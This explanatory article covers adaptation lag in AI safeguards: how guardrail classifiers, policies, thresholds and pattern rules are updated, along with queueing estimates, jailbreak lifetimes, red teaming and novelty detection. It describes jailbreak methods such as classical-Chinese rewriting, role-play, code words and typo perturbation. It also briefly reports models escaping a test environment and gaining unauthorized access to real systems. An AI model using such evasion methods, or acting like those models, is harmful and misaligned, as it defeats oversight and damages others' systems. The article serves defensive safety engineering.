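# Adaptation lag in AI safeguards: handling new jailbreaks and urgent rule changes between updates

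## Why AI safeguards are updated in batches

An AI safeguard is any component that keeps an AI system from producing harmful or forbidden output. Developers prepare most safeguards offline. They test a version, release it, and leave it unchanged until the next release. New attacks and legal demands arrive between releases, and adaptation lag is the time from when one arrives until the deployed safeguard handles it.

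Suppose a user asks a chatbot, in plain modern Chinese, how to make an explosive. A guardrail classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that labels requests or answers as allowed or blocked, stops the request because its training examples included many like it. The user then rewrites the request in classical Chinese, the terse literary language of premodern texts, and only alludes to the explosive. The chatbot's model can still understand the request, but the classifier wasn't trained on that style and lets it through. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists this rewriting among the threats that got past the guardrail of Sangfor, a Chinese security company, between April and June 2026. It is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and it keeps working for everyone who learns it until someone changes part of the safeguard.

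### The parts of a safeguard and how each one changes

The innermost layer of safeguards is the model's own safety training. Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developer fine-tunes it on examples of the behaviour it should show, including refusals. A program repeatedly compares the model's output on each example with the desired output and adjusts the model's numerical weights slightly to reduce the difference. The model's other abilities depend on the same weights, so a change to its refusals can disturb those abilities too. Ming and colleagues call this layer expensive to update. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, writes that since February 2026 it has strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards "with each successive launch", which hints at the timing of updates.

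Guardrails can use an input classifier to check the request before the model answers and an output classifier to check the answer before the user gets it. *SoK*, a survey of such guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), counts a jailbreak as successful only when it defeats both the guardrail and the model's own training. Checking requests and answers separately can miss attacks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that attackers got models to use innocent code words for chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless by itself. Anthropic now has one classifier judge the request and answer together. A first check that takes little compute screens all traffic and passes on only the suspicious exchanges. In a month of live use, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

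A written policy defines what a classifier should block. For Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk "dual use" work, low-risk "dual use" work, and benign tasks such as debugging. Editing the policy usually doesn't change what the classifier blocks. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people label thousands of examples according to the policy and the developer trains the classifier on those labels, but the classifier is never given the text of the policy. A new policy therefore requires new labels and retraining. The gpt-oss-safeguard models avoid this by taking the policy as an input along with each item to be judged. However, they are slower and need more computing power, and OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples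 can still be more accurate.

Many classifiers produce a score, and the system blocks whatever scores above a chosen threshold. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, returns a number between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, along with a yes-or-no flag. Moving a threshold requires no training, but it affects every borderline decision at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this trade-off in terms of a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks anyway. The company made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. As a result, a weak jailbreak tends to get through only requests within the margin, while the dangerous ones beyond it stay blocked.

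Pattern rules are cruder. Microsoft lets customers of its content-safety service add terms of up to 128 characters to a blocklist, which catches only exact matches. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco uses YARA rules, a format from malware detection that combines text patterns with logical conditions. Such rules work well against attacks that reuse a template. A rule could stop one circulating copy of the classical-Chinese request but would probably miss the next rewritten version.

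Account controls restrict individual users but don't fix the safeguard, so other people can still exploit the same weakness. When a review finds a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to "immediately revoke access", and the user can appeal.

| Part | What a change requires | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's safety training | Fine-tuning, then testing the whole model again | Expensive, according to Ming and colleagues, who give no duration |
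| Guardrail classifier | New labelled examples, retraining, staged release | Days to weeks |
| Written policy | Redrafting, then usually retraining the classifier | As long as the retraining; less where the model takes the policy as an input, as OpenAI reports |
| Blocking threshold | A new number and a check of the decisions it shifts | No training time; the check sets the pace |
| Pattern rule | Writing the pattern and testing it on stored prompts | Usually within five minutes of entry for a Microsoft blocklist term |
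| Account control | Reviewing flagged activity, then suspending the account | At once after the review, by OpenAI's stated aim |

These times cover different parts of the update process. Microsoft's five minutes start after somebody has entered the term. Microsoft's *Quickstart* gives five to ten hours for a trained category, but the customer must first collect at least 50 examples and evaluate the result afterwards. The "several days to weeks" that Swanda and colleagues report cover only the staged release of a new classifier. Sangfor's manual cycle, from discovery to redeployment, took between a few days and two weeks per threat.

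Two of Anthropic's safeguard updates are documented from start to finish. On June 12, 2026, the US government restricted Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic had a retrained classifier ready by June 30. Anthropic had withdrawn the model from all users in the meantime, so it had a strong reason to work quickly. Some of those 18 days were spent reviewing the evidence with the government, so the engineering took at most 18 days. The other update was a planned improvement. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes "several weeks" of rewriting the rules, consulting experts, producing training data, retraining and checking. After the update, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

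### Thresholds and the F1 score in numbers

Suppose a team tests a classifier at two thresholds on 1,000 requests that people have labelled, 100 as harmful and 900 as harmless.

| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, missed | Harmless, blocked | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 30 | 81.8 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 5 | 80.0 |

The F1 score combines two shares: how many of the harmful requests the classifier caught (90 of 100 in the first row) and how many of the blocked requests were really harmful (90 of 120). Written with counts, it is

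F1 = 100 × 2C / (2C + M + W),

where C is the number of harmful requests caught, M the number missed and W the number of harmless requests wrongly blocked. The first row gives 100 × 180 / 220, or 81.8.

The two settings have almost the same F1, but the stricter one stops 20 more harmful requests and blocks 25 more harmless ones, so a team can't tell them apart by F1 alone. Ming and colleagues report a real case that is more extreme. Before retraining, Sangfor's guardrail had an F1 of 84 on a set of role-play jailbreaks, even though it blocked 67% of the harmless items along with 97% of the harmful ones. Those rates imply that the set had about two harmful items for every harmless one, which kept the score high.

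Live traffic has the opposite mix. If the same 100 harmful requests were among a million instead of a thousand, the classifier at threshold 0.5 would block about 33,000 harmless requests while catching 90 of the harmful ones, and its F1 would drop to roughly 0.5 out of 100. A good score on a test set is therefore weak evidence that an update is fit to release.

### The case for scheduled releases

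Teams that release safeguard updates every few weeks mostly have good reasons for batching them, even though *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that new jailbreak variants emerge "almost daily". A team that wants to update faster has to find another way to meet the needs that batching serves.

Labels are slow to produce because people have to make or at least check them. They also have to be very accurate. Swanda and colleagues point out that the error rate in the labels of harmless examples must be lower than the false positive rate (the share of harmless requests blocked) that the team is willing to accept. A team that wants to block no more than one harmless request in a thousand, but has mislabelled one in a hundred of its harmless examples, cannot tell whether it has met its target. At Sangfor, where analysts, annotators and engineers worked on each threat in turn, the manual process could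 handle three or four new threats a month.

Testing is another reason to batch updates. Retraining can unintentionally change verdicts, so Cisco's team compares the new version with the old one on stored prompts and has people review the differences. The team then runs the new version in shadow mode, recording its decisions on live traffic without acting on them, before gradually moving customers to it. Much of this testing and rollout takes about the same effort whether a release fixes one attack or five, so batching reduces the work per fix.

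Customers build on a safeguard's current behaviour, so updates can disrupt their systems. OpenAI warns that customers' rules based on its moderation scores may need recalibrating when it upgrades the model behind them. For example, a forum that blocks posts scoring above 0.7 would stop blocking a post if an upgrade lowered its score to 0.6. OpenAI's *Moderations*, a technical reference page, therefore lists a version dated September 2024 beside the "latest" one. An earlier notice, quoted in *Moderation Model Changed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gave one day's warning of an update and directed customers who wanted a static version to a "stable" model. Customers who stay on a fixed version get more predictable behaviour but miss later fixes.

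Auditing provides a similar argument for batching, though the evidence is thinner. A test result applies to the version tested, so each update can bring more testing and paperwork. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards as they stood before and after the June change, so one new classifier meant more outside testing. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities. Cisco keeps a tagged record of every release of its pattern rules, partly to have an audit trail. None of these examples shows an auditor demanding infrequent updates.

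Finally, a bad change can reach every user at once. Swanda and colleagues cite security vendors whose faulty updates broke their customers' systems, including CrowdStrike in July 2024. Over-strict AI safeguards do milder damage, but just as widely. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in the week of Fable 5's launch, the question "What is protein?" made the system switch to a weaker model, though the same question got a normal answer later that week. The June fix blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

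The reasons for batching updates apply most to the trained parts of a safeguard, such as classifiers. A pattern rule needs no training set and has a fairly predictable effect, so Cisco releases rules quickly and classifiers more slowly, and a temporary fix can start with rules.

### New forms and new content

A safeguard that worked at release can fall behind when a familiar harm appears in an unfamiliar form. The explosives request in classical Chinese is one example, and Ming and colleagues also describe harmful requests wrapped in role-play or rewritten in mathematical symbols. The policy already covers the content, so no one has to reconsider the rule, but the classifier needs new examples. These should include both harmful and harmless requests in the new form, because if the training data contains classical Chinese only in attacks, the classifier will learn to block classical Chinese.

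A safeguard can also fall behind when a request is worded ordinarily but its subject is new to the safeguard. Sangfor's guardrail let through requests for help with gambling because its training had never covered the subject. Customers were the main source of reports about such gaps; a bank, for instance, might notice the requests in its own traffic. A new law has the same effect when it forbids something previously allowed. Fixed categories make the problem harder. Meta's Llama Guard classifier has 14, and according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), a customer can exempt a category, but structural changes require retraining. Some gaps exist from the first day because, as *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) notes, what an off-the-shelf classifier learned to flag may differ from what the company deploying it prohibits.

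When a safeguard has to cover a new kind of content, somebody must decide what is prohibited before anyone can label examples. A gambling rule, for instance, has to distinguish coaching a person in how to bet from warning against gambling, even though both use nearly the same vocabulary. Rewriting the policy is therefore the first step for gambling, but it doesn't help with a jailbreak that disguises a prohibited request in classical Chinese. A model that takes the policy as an input is well suited to handling a new rule, because the change is a paragraph of text. It has an advantage against a new disguise only if it can recognize the disguised content. It can also be harder to tell when the delay begins for a jailbreak, because its first use may go unrecorded, whereas a law has a date on which it takes effect.

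## Measuring the delay and what it costs

A team can measure adaptation lag by recording six moments for each threat. The table shows these moments for a hypothetical jailbreak against a safeguard that its team updates every 30 days.

| Moment | Date in the example | Days since the previous moment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First use of the attack | March 1 | |
| Detection (a person or a monitor flags it) | March 9 | 8 |
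| Confirmation (the team reproduces it) | March 10 | 1 |
| Fix ready | March 12 | 2 |
| Fix tested | March 13 | 1 |
| Fix live everywhere | March 29 | 16 |

The lag is 28 days. More than half of that is in the last stage, when the tested fix waited 15 days for the March 28 release and then took a day to reach every customer. If releases had been weekly, with one on March 14, the fix would have been live on March 15 and the lag would have been 14 days. The 12 days from first use to the end of testing would have stayed the same, because the release schedule affects only the wait after testing.

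A team can estimate when a confirmed attack was first used by searching stored prompts for earlier copies, but the oldest copy it finds may not be the first. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the history of 76 jailbreaks from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which ones worked. They treated each jailbreak as new on the day its votes peaked, which made the jailbreaks look newer than they were. A team that measures the delay from detection makes a similar error. Its figures can even improve when its monitoring gets worse, because an attack that nobody notices is never recorded.

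The end of the lag can be unclear too. Some customers stay on an older version, so a team should record how much of its traffic the new one covers. For models that people can download, the lag may never end. Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark LLMs* that no company can patch a copy saved on someone's laptop.

### The cost of waiting for a release

Suppose a team releases an update every T days, and threats arrive evenly over the cycle. A fix that is ready u days after the last release waits T − u days for the next one. Since u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to T, the mean wait is T/2 and the longest is T. The total delay also includes the time to build, test and roll out the fix, which was 4 days in the example. With a 30-day cycle, a confirmed threat therefore remains unfixed for 15 + 4 = 19 days on average and 30 + 4 = 34 days at worst.

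Little's law, a result from queueing theory, converts this delay into the number of threats open at any one time:

open threats = arrival rate × mean time open.

If every threat stays open for 19 days, the threats open today are the ones that arrived in the last 19 days. Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor's guardrail faced 15 new threats in two months, which is 7.5 a month or 0.25 a day. At that rate, 0.25 × 19 = 4.75 threats are open on an average day. A team that releases each fix on demand, within 2 days of confirming the threat, has 0.5 open.

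| Release schedule | Mean wait (days) | Work (days) | Mean time open (days) | Threats open at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every 30 days | 15 | 4 | 19 | 4.75 |
| Every 7 days | 3.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| Every day | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| On demand | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Moving from monthly to weekly releases saves 11.5 days per threat, but moving from weekly to daily saves only 3 more, because the four days of work remain. These figures count only the time after a threat is confirmed. If attacks go unnoticed for 8 days and take another day to confirm, as in the example, that adds 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 open threats to every row. The on-demand team then has 2.75 open threats instead of 0.5, and it doesn't yet know about most of them.

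The assumption of even arrivals may be too optimistic. If attackers start probing each new version on the day it comes out, they will find many of its weaknesses early in the cycle, and the mean wait will be longer than T/2.

### When threats arrive faster than fixes

Little's law gives a stable number only if the team closes threats as fast as they arrive. If 7.5 arrive each month and the team can close four, which was about the limit of Sangfor's manual process, the backlog grows by 3.5 a month and reaches 42 after a year. If the team handles threats in order, one that arrives at the end of that year waits about ten and a half months for its fix. More frequent releases would not help this team, because it has no finished fixes to put in them.

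Capacity that only just exceeds the arrival rate still leaves long delays, since attacks tend to come in clusters and some take much longer to fix than others. In the standard queueing model, where both arrivals and repair times vary at random, the mean time open is

1 / (capacity − arrival rate).

If 7.5 threats arrive each month, a team that can handle 8 a month has a mean delay of two months. A team that can handle 10 has a mean delay of 0.4 months, or 12 days, so a quarter more capacity removes four-fifths of the delay. A real team's numbers will differ, but any team that is always busy will be slow to respond to new threats.

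### Expected harm

A count of open threats treats a jailbreak that produces rude poems like one that produces working malware. A rough estimate of the damage is

expected harm = attempts per day × attack success rate × days open × harm per success.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) gives realistic values for the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain harmful output. It counts an attempt as successful when at least four of five judges rule the answer harmful. Across the two kinds of attack tested on all three models, the rate was 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

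Suppose people try 100 times a day to get a model to write phishing emails, and each success costs victims $200. At a success rate of 2.72%, a jailbreak that stays open for 19 days leads to about 52 successes and $10,000 of harm. One that stays open for 2 days leads to about five successes and $1,100 of harm. The shorter delay reduces the harm by a factor of 9.5, while the success rates for the most and least robust of the three models differ only by a factor of three.

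Every input to the formula is uncertain. A success rate depends on what the testers count as success, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives differing criteria as one reason why published rates vary. Errors by the automated judge also affect the rate. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) checked its judge against human labels on 600 attempts and found that it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successful. With those error rates, a measured success rate of 5% would correspond to a true rate of about 3.6%, because there are so many failed attempts that false alarms outnumber missed jailbreaks. A measured rate of 50% would correspond to a true rate of about 64%.

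Attempts also don't arrive at a steady rate. In the JailbreakChat votes that Piet and colleagues analysed, a few jailbreaks at a time became popular and then gave way to others. A day of delay does more harm while an attack is spreading than after most people have moved on, so a team with daily counts should add up the harm day by day instead of multiplying the length of the delay by a daily average.

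The formula breaks down when a single success could be catastrophic, for instance if it gave someone the missing step in making a biological weapon. It adds up successes as if each did separate damage, but here the first one may do all of it. It also needs a figure for the harm per success, and nobody has a sound way to estimate one for an event that has never happened. The more useful quantity is the chance of at least one success:

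1 − (1 − s)ⁿ,

where s is the success rate and n the number of attempts, on the assumption that attempts succeed or fail independently. Take 10 attempts a day at a success rate of 2.72%. Over 19 days the chance of at least one success is 99.5%, and over 2 days it is still 42%. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chances are 17% and 2%. Faster repair helps in both cases, but a team that can't accept a 2% chance has to block access while it works on the fix, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Fable 5 in June.

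The same expression applies to a single persistent attacker, who has an even chance of succeeding within about 25 attempts if the success rate per attempt is 2.72%, and within about eight if it is 8.19%.

### Frozen detectors against unfamiliar attacks

The harm a delay causes depends on how badly the old safeguard handles the new attack. If a classifier stopped most attacks it had never seen, waiting a month for retraining would matter little. Researchers have measured how well safeguards handle new attacks in several ways, and their results range from almost no loss to near-total failure.

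The most reassuring result comes from Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*. They trained a classifier based on BERT, a small language model, to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. It missed 1.7% of jailbreaks when the test set contained the same types as the training data. They then removed one type at a time from the training data and tested the classifier on that type alone. It missed 4% of jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character and 8% of those that offer a moral argument for breaking the rules. It missed 0%, 0% and 4% of the jailbreaks in three other types.

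Those three types are closely related, however, because they all tell the model that it has special privileges or is running in an unrestricted mode. Removing one therefore left similar prompts in the training data. The classifier did worst on the moral arguments, which were the most distinctive type. Some examples of a "removed" type probably also stayed in the training data, because the team had sorted most of the jailbreaks into types with another classifier that was just over 80% accurate. The prompts were mostly from 2022 and 2023, and people had written them by hand in English.

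To test the effect of time, Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of prompts from early 2023 and ran it unchanged on the next nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose slowly, from 0.2% to 5.5%. In a version of the experiment that began with one week of data, detectors retrained with human labels every week caught 99.8% of jailbreaks, and those retrained every two months caught 99.6%. Both blocked 0.3% of harmless prompts. For attacks that evolve gradually, a team would gain almost nothing by retraining weekly instead of every two months.

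The detector did worse against attacks of a different kind. The researchers tested it on two methods it had never seen, in which a program, not a person, searches for text that gets past a model's training. Despite weekly retraining, it caught only 14% and 10% of the prompts that led to harmful answers. The study also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or try to evade it, so its figures for gradual change are probably optimistic.

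*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports a much larger fall. Young tested ten publicly available guardrail classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI, fell from 87.1% to 41.5%.

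The mix of prompts does not explain the fall, even though the new set contained few harmless prompts and the public set contained many. Young's counts imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones. It may have seen some of the public prompts in training, though Young notes that the study can't prove this. The new prompts were also harder. Many hid the request in a business or research setting, and one was just a question from a supposed supplier about how to get into a company's vendor database. A classifier trained to recognize bomb recipes could miss that prompt without being out of date. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, much smaller than the 57-point fall.

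Young concludes that buyers should judge a guardrail mainly by how little its score drops on new prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did best by that measure, falling from 56.2% to 49.7%. But it also misjudged about a third of the harmless prompts, as did the only classifier that scored higher on the new set. A classifier that blocks many prompts of every kind will catch more new attacks, so a test on unfamiliar attacks also needs unfamiliar harmless prompts.

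Ming and colleagues tested frozen guardrails on the threats that Sangfor encountered in 2026. On new forms of request, Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 93 for classical Chinese and 86 for role-play. On new content, it had an F1 of 63 for gambling, 55 for misinformation that could lead to physical harm and 21 for misinformation about territorial sovereignty. Some of the gap reflects a difference in policy between Sangfor and Qwen3Guard's developer. The scores also depend on the choice of examples. On a second set of classical-Chinese attacks, which the researchers reproduced from a published method, the guardrail's F1 was 61 instead of 93.

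Together, the studies suggest that how much a new attack differs from the training data matters more than the detector's age. A team can estimate its own exposure by repeating the experiment by Hawkins and colleagues, as long as it removes whole groups of related attacks, not just single types.

### How long jailbreaks keep working

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them succeeded in 95% of attempts on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. This is the best-known figure on the lifetime of jailbreaks, but it measures how long people had been sharing the prompt, which may not have worked the whole time.

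A better measurement in the same study comes from tests of widely shared jailbreaks on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. On average, the jailbreaks succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. OpenAI had apparently changed little in the first three months and a great deal in the next five. The November model even refused to add 1 and 1 when the question came inside one of the old jailbreaks, so it had probably learned to recognize the jailbreak text itself. But the fix was narrow. The strongest jailbreak still worked in 47.7% of attempts, and in 85.7% when a tenth of the words had random typos.

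Models and safeguards have changed greatly since then, but newer checks still find old attacks that work. In May 2025, Fire and colleagues reported that a method posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier still worked on many leading models. They told several of the companies, but some didn't reply and others said jailbreaks fell outside their bug bounty programmes. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) tested hidden instructions designed to make an AI agent leak data. The 20 most effective templates succeeded in 5% to 15% of runs, and several of them had been public since at least 2023. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a security researcher's claim that a jailbreak he had described in July still worked on Anthropic's chatbots and that the company had not answered his emails.

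Other results suggest that attacks have shorter lifetimes. *JailMeter* (2026) re-ran 11 published methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families and found lower success rates on the newer models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a tester describes breaking one model in about ten minutes with an already public attack, and needing more than seven hours to break a model released six months later. But *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt published attacks from their papers, and the strongest succeeded more than 90% of the time on up to eight of the ten models tested.

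Much of this disagreement goes away if one separates the exact text of a jailbreak from the technique behind it. Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI expect word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because companies patch the ones that circulate widely. They therefore rewrote 67 techniques, most of them public, and combined them in new ways. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations on each of four leading models. They counted a jailbreak as "universal" if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated cost of $58 and $278 per jailbreak. When an experienced tester chose 500 combinations by hand, the numbers rose to 385 and 231.

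Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers credit more than a year of work on several layers of defence at both companies. The result shows that a developer can block familiar tricks as well as familiar texts, but it doesn't show that either model is secure, because the searches left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Progress can also be uneven within one company. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks for biological weapons, whereas hand-picked combinations had produced ten in Grok 4.3. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3.

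A team that measures its own lag should therefore decide in advance what counts as handling an attack. If it stops timing when the reported prompt no longer works, the same attack can still succeed with a few typos added. For a stricter test, the team can have someone who hasn't seen the training data for the fix write new rewordings of the attack, and stop timing when the success rate of those rewordings falls below a set limit.

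Lag statistics also have to include attacks that are still unfixed. Suppose a team has confirmed ten attacks, closed eight in an average of 10 days, and left two open for 200 days so far. If it averages only the closed cases, it will report a lag of 10 days. A better measure is the share of attacks still open after 7, 30 and 90 days, which here is at least 20% at each point.

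## Noticing new attacks and gaps in a running system

A team can't start fixing a safeguard until it knows the safeguard has failed. In the 28-day example above, nobody flagged the jailbreak for the first 8 days. Failures are easy to overlook because a successful jailbreak looks like any other answered request in the system's records. The team has to hear about the failure from someone or go looking for it.

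### Complaints, outside reports and red teams

Customer complaints are easy to collect, and they reveal over-blocking quickly because users whose harmless questions are refused have a reason to complain. They reveal missed harm mainly when the customer and the attacker are different people, since a user whose own jailbreak works has a reason to keep quiet. For example, a bank might report a jailbreak after reading the requests that the public sends to its chatbot.

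Outside researchers report jailbreaks that work, but their claims vary in quality. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute says that Twitter makes models look very easy to break, while companies' papers can make them look hard to break. The company and the finder sometimes disagree about whether a jailbreak worked. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026, and that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak.

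A team has to try a reported prompt many times before it dismisses the report. If the prompt works 5% of the time, the team needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. A team that tries it once and gets a refusal may close the report on a jailbreak that attackers can use just by repeating it.

An internal red team attacks the safeguard on its owner's behalf. Unlike a complaint, it can reveal a weakness before anyone else uses it, but it finds only what its members think of trying. The experienced tester who worked with Timm and colleagues beat their random search, but the hand-picked attacks tended to do best and worst where the random ones did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a subject area. Both sets of attacks also drew on the same list of techniques, so neither could expose a weakness to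 a technique that wasn't on it.

A wider range of attackers finds more kinds of attack. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark in which AI models attack other AI models, found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks by pooling three attacker models as by using the best one alone. Competitions bring in a wider range of human attackers. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its safety tests, lists 4,508 participants in a November 2026 contest, of whom 1,179 broke at least one model. Most of them broke none, so a company with only five testers could easily have five who would find nothing. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes across 19 such contests.

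Sangfor relies on people to find new jailbreak techniques because Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection unreliable. The company's security team gathers techniques from customer feedback, its own exercises, recent research papers and security forums. The team writes a description of each technique and collects at least 30 examples of it before retraining begins.

### Searching past traffic

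Reading a random sample of conversations is a poor way to find rare attacks. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, ten of which contain a new jailbreak, and reviewers read 1,000 of the million. They would read one of the jailbreak conversations every 100 days on average, and would still have to recognize it.

A search works better once the team knows what to look for. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity test records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, reports three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to an organization's real systems. These incidents involved models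 misbehaving in tests rather than customers using jailbreaks, but the delay has the same cause. The evidence was already in the transcripts, and Anthropic found it only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

When a team searches stored prompts to find out when a confirmed jailbreak first appeared, it can also see which variants people have tried. The search can't cover conversations that the company has deleted or never stored.

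Some systems use a second classifier to look for requests that the first one missed. Ming and colleagues criticize this approach in their paper on Lattice, another self-updating guardrail, because no one notices an attack that gets past both classifiers. This is a serious weakness if the two were trained on similar data.

### A novelty score, step by step

Other detectors look for requests that are unusual in themselves. Many of them respond to odd phrasing, which helps them catch encoded text or a sudden switch to classical Chinese, but they miss requests for help with gambling written in everyday language. According to Ming and colleagues, AdaptiveGuard has this weakness because it retrains only when its detector of unusual inputs fires. Sangfor therefore added a score based on the conversation's topic.

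The system first removes the fixed template around each conversation. It then uses a model called BGE-M3 to turn the remaining text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. To compare two texts, the system treats their embeddings as arrows and computes the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

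The novelty score of a conversation is its mean distance to the ten closest examples in the guardrail's training data:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀) / 10.

Suppose the training data happens to include two gambling examples, each at a distance of 0.10 from a request for betting advice. The next eight nearest examples concern other subjects and lie at 0.50. The score is (2 × 0.10 + 8 × 0.50) / 10 = 0.42. If the score used only the nearest example, it would be 0.10 and the subject would look familiar. Averaging over ten keeps a few stray examples from hiding a gap.

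The system decides which scores are high by scoring every training example in the same way against the rest of the training data. The threshold is the 99th percentile of those scores, which only 1% of the training examples exceed. If the threshold is 0.30, the system keeps the betting request for further analysis.

Since the threshold comes from the training data, the share of live traffic the system keeps can differ from 1%. It would keep about 10,000 of a million conversations if customers asked about the same things as the training examples, but many more if they often asked about harmless subjects missing from the training data, such as a new phone.

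For this reason the system groups similar conversations among those it has kept into clusters, and passes a cluster to Sangfor's security team only when it has at least 30 members. The team decides whether the cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise. If it is a new harm, its conversations become the examples for the next round of retraining. The system recomputes the novelty threshold with each new version of the guardrail, so that a category the guardrail has learned no longer counts as novel.

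The minimum of 30 requests saves reviewers' time but adds to the delay. If three people a day ask for betting advice and the system keeps adding their requests to the same cluster, reviewers see it after ten days. At one request every two days, they see it after two months. That may be acceptable for gambling, but waiting for 30 requests about a biological weapon is not, so a team could set a lower minimum for clusters close to its most dangerous categories.

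The score also measures unfamiliarity rather than error. A harmful request can score low if harmless examples in the training data cover its subject well. Once gambling examples are in the training data, gambling requests will score low even if the retrained guardrail still misclassifies many of them. Someone has to test the guardrail to learn whether it classifies them correctly.

### Running continuous validation

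Continuous validation means testing the deployed safeguard repeatedly between releases. The tests should go through the same interface that customers use, because a team that tests its classifier separately won't notice if a configuration error has disconnected the classifier from the chatbot. The test account needs an exemption from automatic suspension, or the account controls will end the test.

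The table sets out a plausible daily run for a medium-sized team, with a larger test once a week.

| Part of the test | Size | How the team renews it | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks already fixed, in 40 families | 10 rewordings per family each day | New rewordings for every run | 4 successes in one family |
| Recent attacks from papers, forums and contests | 100 prompts each day | Replacement every month | Any success that a person confirms |
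| Harmless requests | 3,000 each day | A new, checked sample of traffic every month | 10 blocked requests |
| Attacks that adapt to the replies | 20 goals, 15 rounds each, every week | An attacker model writes them during the test | Any success that a person confirms |

The alarm levels are based on how often chance alone would set them off. Suppose each rewording of a fixed attack still succeeds 2% of the time. With 40 families tested daily, an alarm at three successes out of ten rewordings in a family would go off by chance about once a month, and an alarm at four about once every two years. If half of one family's rewordings started working again, the alarm at four would have an 83% chance of catching it on the first day.

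An alarm on the total number of successes would be much weaker. The team expects 8 successes among the 400 attempts, and a family with 5 successes brings the total to about 13. A total that high occurs by chance in about one run in 16, so the team would probably ignore it.

Suppose the safeguard normally blocks one in 1,000 harmless requests. In a run of 3,000, the team then expects 3 blocked requests, and chance would produce 10 or more only about once in 900 runs. If the rate rose to five in 1,000, an alarm set at 10 blocked requests would go off in 93% of runs. With only 300 harmless requests per run, the same increase would mean one or two blocked requests instead of none, and the team couldn't tell it from chance.

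These calculations treat the attempts as independent. If the team sends the same text every day, it will mostly get the same result, which is one reason to reword the attacks.

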